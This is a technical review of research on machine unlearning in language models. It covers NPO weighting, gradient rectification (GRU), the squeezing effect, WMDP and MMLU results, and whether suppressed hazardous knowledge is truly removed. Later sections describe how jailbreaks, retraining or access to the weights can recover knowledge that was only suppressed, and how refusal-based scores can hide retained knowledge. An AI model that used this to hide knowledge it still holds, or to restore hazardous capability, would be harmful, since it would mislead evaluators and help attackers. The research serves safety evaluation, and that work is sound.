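This looks unlike GA, but its gradient is GA's gradient multiplied by a weight for each example:

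$$w(s_u)=\frac{2\,p(s_u;\theta)^{\beta}}{p(s_u;\theta)^{\beta}+p(s_u;\theta_o)^{\beta}}$$

Before unlearning, the two probabilities are equal and the weight is 1. With $\beta=1$, the weight drops to 0.18 once the text is a tenth as likely as it was originally. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes GA.

Wang and colleagues asked whether this weight does more than stop the unlearning early. They found that it tends to favour examples whose removal does little harm to other knowledge, but these examples also contribute less to unlearning. The weighting is also sometimes wrong. With $\beta=1$, removing many of the examples with weights between 0.4 and 0.6 was especially harmful to the rest of the model.

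A weight for a whole example is also crude, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the probability of one token in a ten-token answer falls from 0.9 to 0.001, the whole answer becomes 900 times less likely. With $\beta=1$, NPO then almost stops unlearning the other nine tokens, even if their probabilities are still high. Token-wise NPO avoids this by applying the same formula to each token's probability. Its G-effect was strongly negative on target data and close to zero elsewhere.

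The token weights are hard to interpret. In an answer about an invented author who won the "Irwin Literary Prize", token-wise NPO gave a low weight to "Ir", part of the prize's name, and a relatively high one to "his". Wang and colleagues don't know whether this is a flaw or a difference between how models and people process text. A simpler explanation is that the model may have unlearned the name first, since the formula gives a token a low weight when its probability has already dropped.

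### Other objectives and the retention term

Preference optimisation (PO) raises the probability of a replacement answer but does not directly lower the original answer's. In G-effect measurements, PO removed target knowledge only in the early steps and later helped the model relearn it.

Representation misdirection (RMU) minimises the squared distance between the model's internal activations $\phi$ on target text and a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by a number $c$:

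$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{s_u\sim D_u}\,\frac{1}{|s_u|-1}\sum_i\big\|\phi(s_u^{<i};\theta)-c\,u\big\|^2$$

Its G-effect depended heavily on $c$ and on which layer it disturbed, and disturbing the middle layers worked best. Like GA, it damaged other knowledge about as much as it affected the target.

For GA, the G-effect was much larger in the shallow layers, those nearest the input, than in the middle and deep ones. Because earlier research had located general knowledge in shallow layers, Wang and colleagues conclude that unlearning distorts it. The G-effect shows only where the updates affect the loss most, not what kind of knowledge those layers hold.

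Because every objective still did some harm, Wang and colleagues also compared three retention terms, each added to NPO. KL regularisation and ordinary training on retain data both helped, but KL regularisation had the stronger effect, so they recommend it as the default. The third term, meant to keep internal activations unchanged, gave unstable results.

### How the objectives compare on TOFU

Wang and colleagues then tested the objectives, each with KL regularisation, on all three TOFU tasks using Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task. Extraction strength (ES) should be high on retain data and low on target data. TOFU's own scores are model utility (MU), which measures retention, and forget quality (FQ), which measures removal. FQ is given as a logarithm, so a perfect score is 0.

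| Method | Retain ES | Target ES | MU | Log FQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.8277 | 0.7735 | 0.6345 | −32.13 |
| GA | 0.0300 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −12.42 |
| NPO | 0.1747 | 0.0764 | 0.5285 | −9.96 |
| Weighted GA | 0.4709 | 0.0053 | 0.6438 | −16.33 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.5017 | 0.0160 | 0.6348 | −32.13 |
| PO | 0.5572 | 0.8437 | 0.6466 | −28.85 |
| RMU | 0.1262 | 0.0000 | 0.5801 | −21.44 |

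The two new methods do far better on ES than GA and NPO because they remove almost all the target text while keeping much more of the rest. PO made the model better at reciting the target answers. Wang and colleagues recommend weighted GA as the default because it performs well and has only one setting to tune.

The improved methods still do considerable damage. Even with KL regularisation, weighted GA reduced retain ES by 43% of its original value and token-wise NPO reduced it by 39%. Weighted GA did better on the 10% task, where it reduced retain ES by about 20% and left target ES at 0.0287.

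The comparison may also be unfair to NPO. Wang and colleagues gave the KL term no adjustable weight, to simplify the experiments, but in their work on evaluation, a higher weight on the retention term had greatly improved NPO's results on the same task. Some of the RMU figures may also be wrong, because the published results list four identical ES values for Phi-1.5 and Llama-2-7B on the 1% task, which looks like a copying error.

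TOFU's own scores give a different picture. Judged by MU, weighted GA and token-wise NPO did no damage at all. Judged by FQ, NPO was the best method, and token-wise NPO was no closer to a model that had never seen the target authors than the untouched model was. One possible reason is that FQ measures the size of a difference and ignores its direction. A model that has forgotten too much can therefore score as badly as one that has forgotten nothing. Even NPO's −9.96 means a p-value below 0.0001, so all the methods in the table clearly failed this test. (The paper's main text swaps the definitions of FQ and MU, but its results have the right labels.)

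Wang and colleagues reply that their methods retain more than NPO and are therefore more practical. They treat the 5% task as an exception to the general agreement between full removal and matching a retrained model. However, NPO also had a better FQ than both new methods with Llama-2-7B on the 10% task, scoring −12.19 against −24.86 for weighted GA and −13.48 for token-wise NPO. Wang and colleagues concede that more work is needed, because of the disagreement, on which scores to trust and which standard to adopt.

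### Has weighted GA held up?

Later work offers clearer support for weighting tokens than for weighted GA as the best method. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) credits weighted GA with reducing excessive unlearning on examples the model has already forgotten. It also describes a follow-up by Puning Yang, Wang and others, which found it useful to weight by how far the model has already unlearned something and by how important it is. Combining the two, in a method called SatImp, worked best.

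In an independent comparison, Yüce and colleagues searched for good settings for each method and found that weighted GA scored better than NPO. RMU did better still on TOFU's 10% task, the only TOFU task they tested it on. They selected layer 4 for RMU through this search, whereas Wang and colleagues had used layer 21 for Llama-2-7B. Yüce and colleagues warn that results in this field are unusually sensitive to such choices, so scores from different papers are often not comparable.

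*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the results least favourable to weighted GA. It tested three Llama 3 models on all three TOFU tasks, with a retention term for every method. NPO had a better overall score than weighted GA in eight of the nine comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter model on the 10% task, NPO scored 0.63 and weighted GA scored 0.52. Weighted GA usually retained at least as much as NPO but removed less, whereas in the Llama-2-7B results above, its removal was nearly complete and its weakness was retention.

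### Suppressed answers can return in other words

Li and colleagues focused mainly on a problem that weighting doesn't solve. They asked a model in which language an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, typically writes. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model replied, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the original wording had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and its word-overlap score from 1.00 to 0.20, but the model still gave the fact.

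They call the cause the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1, so lowering one raises others. Gradient ascent (GA) also raises each alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely alternatives, which are often other ways of saying the same thing, gain the most.

Their remedy is to suppress these alternatives too. They call the outputs in which the model has most confidence its "beliefs". The first version of the method, BS-T, works on tokens. At each position it takes the $k$ likeliest tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and mixes them with the target token:

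$$t_i=\lambda\,q_i+(1-\lambda)\,e_{y_i}$$

$q_i$ contains the rescaled probabilities, $e_{y_i}$ puts all its weight on the target token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Training lowers each token's log-probability in proportion to its weight in $t_i$.

A made-up example with three possible tokens shows the difference. The table gives their probabilities before and after one step of size 1 applied directly to the logits, with $k=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$ for BS-T.

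| Token | Before | After GA | After BS-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Likely alternative | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Unlikely alternative | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

BS-T halves the likely alternative's gain in this step, but it removes the target more slowly. The second version, BS-S, samples several confident whole answers from the model and adds them to the target data. This takes more computing but can catch a rephrasing that shares few words with the original.

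To check that squeezing was common, Li and colleagues sampled answers from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had a second language model rate how close each was in meaning to the target answer. The most likely 20% were the closest. Answers from the model after NPO were almost as close, and much closer than those from a model retrained without the target data. During training, both GA and NPO initially made the most likely alternatives more probable. GA later destroyed these alternatives along with the rest of the model's abilities, while under NPO they remained likely. BS-T and BS-S made them steadily less likely throughout training.

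BS-S had the best overall TOFU score in all nine comparisons, but its lead over NPO varied. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 0.60 to NPO's 0.53 on the 5% task, and 0.64 to 0.63 on the 10% task. Li and colleagues also tested on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where random guessing scores 25%. BS-S cut accuracy on biology from 64% to 26% and on cybersecurity from 45% to 27%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 54%. RMU did nearly as well, with 29% on biology, 27% on cybersecurity and 55% on MMLU.

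### From suppressing answers to measuring uncertainty

In an April 2026 homepage announcement, Wang congratulated "Puning and He" on two unlearning papers accepted by the ICML conference, but didn't give the titles. One is Puning Yang's *Distinguishable Deletion*. The other can't be identified from the name "He" alone, and the homepage's publication list includes neither paper.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, argue that GA, weighted GA and NPO all suppress particular tokens without controlling where the probability goes instead, which can produce rephrasings, false statements or gibberish. They say that suppressing the model's beliefs as well doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone must still decide which answers to include, and a poor choice harms both removal and retention.

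Yang and colleagues propose making the model uncertain about the whole subject and then having it refuse to answer. To measure uncertainty, they adapt the free-energy score from out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, reversing its sign and computing it over the logits of every token in the vocabulary. The score is meant to be low when the model has a confident answer and high when it is choosing words more or less at random. Training separates the energies of target and retained content, and the trained model refuses a question when its energy indicates unlearned content. They report average gains of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models over earlier methods, across TOFU, WMDP and MUSE, a benchmark built on news and books.

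However, free energy is an imperfect measure of knowledge. As in a classifier, lowering every logit equally raises the energy without changing the probabilities or the answers. A model could therefore appear to have lost knowledge that it can still express. If it refused to answer whenever the energy was high, anyone who tested it only by asking questions would miss the remaining knowledge.

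## Can hazardous knowledge be removed while the rest of the model stays intact?

Every unlearning objective that Wang and colleagues measured with the G-effect, their estimate of how each training step affects other knowledge, harmed the rest of the model. In *GRU*, Yue Wang, Qizhou Wang and colleagues (2025) correct the training steps without changing the objective. Their method, gradient rectified unlearning (GRU), can be added to gradient ascent (GA), negative preference optimisation (NPO) and most other objectives.

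### Removing the conflicting part of a step

At each step, the algorithm computes two gradients. The unlearning gradient $g_u$ comes from the unlearning objective on a batch of target data, and the retain gradient $g_r$ comes from the ordinary training loss on a batch of retain data. Training moves the parameters against $g_u$. As with the G-effect, a negative dot product $\langle g_u,g_r\rangle$ means that this move makes the model worse on the retain data, to a first approximation. GRU therefore replaces $g_u$ with the nearest vector that has no such conflict:

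$$\tilde g_u=g_u+\frac{\max(-\langle g_u,g_r\rangle,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

If the gradients don't conflict, the added term is zero and the step stays the same. If they do, the formula cancels the part of $g_u$ that points against $g_r$.

Suppose that $g_u=(-2,-1)$ and $g_r=(1,0)$. Their dot product is −2, so the formula adds $2\times(1,0)$ to $g_u$ and gives $(0,-1)$. The corrected step does no first-order harm to retention, but it makes only a fifth as much first-order progress on removal. That progress is the dot product of $g_u$ with the gradient used in training, which is 5 for the original step and 1 for the corrected one. In general, the remaining share is $\sin^2\phi$, where $\phi$ is the angle between $g_u$ and $g_r$. If they point in exactly opposite directions, the corrected step is zero.

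A single batch gives a noisy estimate of the retain gradient, so GRU uses a running average in place of $g_r$:

$$\bar g_r^{(t)}=(1-\gamma)\,\bar g_r^{(t-1)}+\gamma\,g_r^{(t)}$$

A small $\gamma$ averages over many batches, but some of those gradients will be out of date because the parameters have since changed. Finally, GRU clips the corrected gradient, shrinking it to length $\tau$ if it is longer than that:

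$$\tilde g_u\leftarrow \tilde g_u\cdot\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|\tilde g_u\|}\right)$$

Clipping keeps steps small, which matters because the first-order approximation fails for large ones.

On TOFU's 5% task with Llama-2-7B, adding GRU to GA raised model utility (MU), the retention score, from 0 to 0.519, compared with 0.633 for the original model. Clipping without the correction left MU at 0, so the correction was responsible for the gain. Adding GRU also improved the logarithm of forget quality (FQ), the removal score, from −16.93 to −3.52, where 0 is perfect. But −3.52 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003, so the model still differed clearly from one never trained on the target authors.

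A fairer comparison holds retention equal by mixing the original and unlearned parameters, a method from Wang's work on evaluation. With Phi-1.5 on the 5% task and MU held at 90% of its original value, GRU improved log FQ from −28.1 to −15.2 for GA and from −20.1 to −12.9 for NPO. GRU therefore removed knowledge better for the same loss of MU, although all four scores are poor.

The damage was greater on MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether a model can still recite or answer questions about chosen news articles and books. The original model scored 69.4 on questions about retained texts. NPO with ordinary training on retain data (NPO+GD) reduced this to 23.6, and adding GRU raised it only to 30.7. On questions about the target texts, every unlearned model scored 0, while a model retrained without those texts scored 30.1.

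### What the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues prove that the retain loss after a GRU step is no higher than after the same step without GRU if two conditions hold. The step size must be at most $2/L$, where $L$ is an upper limit on how sharply the loss curves. The curvature along the unlearning gradient must also be at least $L\sin^2\phi$, which in the example above is a fifth of $L$.

This guarantee is only relative, so the retain loss can still rise. It also covers only single steps from the same starting point, whereas two full training runs soon reach different parameters. Under a separate theorem, GRU still reaches a local optimum of the unlearning objective unless the two gradients become exactly opposed. That theorem assumes the objective has a lower bound, which is true of NPO but not of GA, so it doesn't cover GA, the method that GRU improved most on TOFU.

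The correction protects only what the retain data represents. TOFU's retain data is about other invented authors, but a developer wants to preserve science, the humanities and everything else the model knows. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and offer a variant called task vector rectified unlearning, which needs no retain data. It trains the model briefly on each target example, or small batch of examples, and records the change in the parameters, called the task vector. Subtracting this vector should remove the example. Before subtracting, the method corrects each vector to avoid harming the other target examples, which it uses in place of retain data.

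They are a strange substitute, since the model is supposed to forget them too. On TOFU, the variant still beat the other methods that don't use retain data. With Llama-2-7B on the 10% task, it reached an MU of 0.47 and a log FQ of −4.92, compared with 0.29 and −8.70 for NPO.

### Results on hazardous knowledge

Researchers usually test for hazardous knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Nathaniel Li, Pan and colleagues created with experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The published version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions. They cover knowledge that is close to the most dangerous material or a component of it, because publishing the material itself would help attackers. To measure how much other knowledge the model retains, researchers usually use MMLU, which *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) describes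 as 15,908 questions across 57 tasks, including mathematics, history and law. Both tests offer four options per question, so guessing gives an accuracy of about 0.25.

Nathaniel Li and colleagues also make a policy case for unlearning. They argue that a company that hosts its own model could remove hazardous knowledge before offering the model to the public, so that jailbreaks could not extract it. They accept that this would also hinder people who defend against attacks, and suggest giving approved researchers access to the unrestricted model. Wang's papers make no comparable case. *GRU* is mainly about privacy and copyright. It mentions illicit use only briefly and treats WMDP as one benchmark among several.

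The table gives accuracy for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. All but the last row come from *GRU*. The last row is what Nathaniel Li and colleagues reported for representation misdirection (RMU), which they introduced alongside WMDP.

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.637 | 0.438 | 0.581 |
| GA | 0.247 | 0.243 | 0.247 |
| GA with GRU | 0.247 | 0.245 | 0.285 |
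| NPO+GD | 0.271 | 0.349 | 0.472 |
| NPO+GD with GRU | 0.264 | 0.352 | 0.503 |
| RMU, changed setting | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| RMU with GRU, changed setting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| RMU, original paper | 0.312 | 0.282 | 0.571 |

GRU raises the MMLU score in all three pairs, but GA with GRU still leaves the model barely better than guessing. NPO+GD with GRU keeps about three-quarters of the original model's margin over chance on MMLU, but it also keeps more than half of the margin on cybersecurity, which it was supposed to remove.

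The RMU comparison makes GRU look more useful than it is. Wang and colleagues set the weight on RMU's retention term to 100 instead of the default 1,200 because they found training unstable. A lower weight gives other knowledge less protection, which probably explains much of the drop in MMLU to 0.41. With the original settings, plain RMU kept MMLU at 0.571, far above the 0.44 that Wang and colleagues obtained with GRU. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), by another team, reports a similar MMLU of 0.569 for RMU, with 0.288 on biology and 0.280 on cybersecurity. GRU might also improve a well-tuned RMU, but these experiments don't test that.

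Projection may still be a good idea. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses a different form of projection and reports lower WMDP accuracy and slightly higher MMLU accuracy than RMU on both Zephyr-7B and Phi-1.5.

An MMLU average can also hide damage close to the target. Nathaniel Li and colleagues found that RMU preserved college biology and college computer science but greatly reduced accuracy on MMLU's virology and computer security questions. Their retain data was general Wikipedia text, which gave RMU no basis for separating introductory virology from dangerous virology. They had also collected harmless biology and computing texts, but RMU worked better without them because similar retain data tended to restore the target knowledge. GRU has a related problem. When the retain data closely resembles the target data, their gradients are more likely to conflict, and each corrected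 step then removes less. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) makes nearby damage easier to see by scoring target biology, retained biology and general knowledge separately.

### Teaching the model to explain a refusal

After unlearning, models often answer hazardous questions with gibberish, and sometimes harmless ones too. In *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to replace the gibberish with reasoned refusals, using a method they call targeted reasoning unlearning (TRU). Task vector rectified unlearning, a different method, is also abbreviated TRU.

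For each target text, a separate reasoning model, made by DeepSeek, writes out why the subject is off limits, followed by a polite refusal that suggests another topic. The model being unlearned then trains to produce both, with gradient difference (GD) as a second term:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{target}}(\theta)+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{GD}}(\theta)$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary training loss on the reasoning and refusals. Liao and colleagues give the GD term a weight of 0.1.

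The reasoning is meant to help the model decide which questions to refuse. When Liao and colleagues trained on refusals alone, the model refused hazardous biology questions more firmly, but its score for giving specific answers to harmless questions fell from 2.56 to 0.15 out of 10. Even with reasoning, what the model refuses depends on how the developer describes the forbidden subject. After the researchers widened the description from "author profile" to "personal information", the model declined to say when the first iPhone came out.

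Liao and colleagues use another language model to score their method, targeted reasoning unlearning. For hazardous questions, this judge scores how well answers avoid the subject, refuse clearly and offer an alternative. The average of these three scores on WMDP biology is 7.0 out of 10 for targeted reasoning unlearning and 1.9 for RMU. But a model that knew the answer and politely declined would score well, while one that had lost the knowledge and replied with nonsense would score badly. The scores measure how a model behaves when asked, so they can't show that it has lost any knowledge.

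Measured by ordinary accuracy, RMU did better than targeted reasoning unlearning in both hazardous subjects, with lower accuracy on the subject itself and higher accuracy on MMLU. For biology, RMU scored 0.312 on the subject and 0.571 on MMLU, while targeted reasoning unlearning scored 0.327 and 0.458. For cybersecurity, RMU scored 0.282 on the subject and 0.571 on MMLU, while targeted reasoning unlearning scored 0.289 and 0.440.

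The method probably removes some knowledge and trains the model to withhold some. The GD term acts directly on the target text, and accuracy near chance is consistent with removal. However, most of the training signal teaches the model to recognise a subject and decline to discuss it, which it could do without losing what it knows. The judge's score fell by less than 0.7 points under jailbreak prompts, translation into other languages and brief retraining on up to 15 examples. This is good evidence that the refusals are stable, but none of these tests measures what the model would know if it stopped refusing.

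### Does a low score mean the knowledge is gone?

Multiple-choice accuracy does not show whether a model still holds the knowledge if the model picks the same letter every time, as Liao and colleagues demonstrate. After GD, their model gave nearly the same output for every question and always favoured option A. When they moved the correct answers from A to D, its accuracy fell from 24% to 0%, although its knowledge had not changed. The GRU results may have the same problem. Five of the ten unlearned models in the main WMDP comparison have exactly the same biology accuracy, 0.2474, as would happen if each of them always picked the same letter.

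A model can also score near chance on questions about hazardous knowledge while its parameters remain unchanged. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) alters Zephyr-7B's internal activations while the model is running. Accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, while MMLU fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%. This is one of the best unlearning results available by these two scores, but the model still stores everything it learned. That may be enough for a company that controls how its model runs, but it offers little protection if someone obtains the parameters and runs the model without the intervention.

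RMU does change the parameters, but the evidence on what it removes is mixed. Nathaniel Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the unlearned model's internal activations, which predicted the right answers only slightly better than chance. They also failed to extract the answers with an automated attack, although they tried it on only one question from each subject. They still caution that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it alters only three layers.

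*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* finds that RMU works mainly by making the model incoherent on hazardous topics, and that a significant proportion of the knowledge remains recoverable. Some knowledge stayed inaccessible, so RMU does more than disrupt the output. Simple classifiers failed to detect that knowledge, but this doesn't prove RMU removed it, because knowledge can be stored in a form they don't detect.

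These findings weaken the policy case for unlearning, which is that a jailbroken model would have no hazardous knowledge to reveal. That holds only if the knowledge is really gone, and a determined attacker will look for ways around suppression. The findings matter less for preventing accidental disclosure, since suppression may still stop an ordinary user from coming across hazardous material by chance.

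### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by filtering hazardous documents out of the training data. Nathaniel Li and colleagues objected that users could restore the missing knowledge by training the model further. Experiments presented at ICLR in 2026 partly address this objection. Models pretrained on filtered data did worse on WMDP biology questions without losing general ability, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material, even with up to 300 million tokens of further training, a far harder test than the 15 examples in the reasoning experiments.

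Filtering also has drawbacks. Developers must decide what to exclude before an expensive training run, and they can't use filtering to repair a finished model. They also have to separate dangerous text from useful science, as they do when choosing target and retain data for unlearning. A model that never learned a fact may still be able to use it if someone supplies the relevant document.

Filtering may also work less well when the danger comes from general skill. A model that is good at programming and reasoning can probably work out many cyberattacks even if its training data never described them. Unlearning would have the same problem, since removing the skills behind those attacks would also make the model worse at programming.
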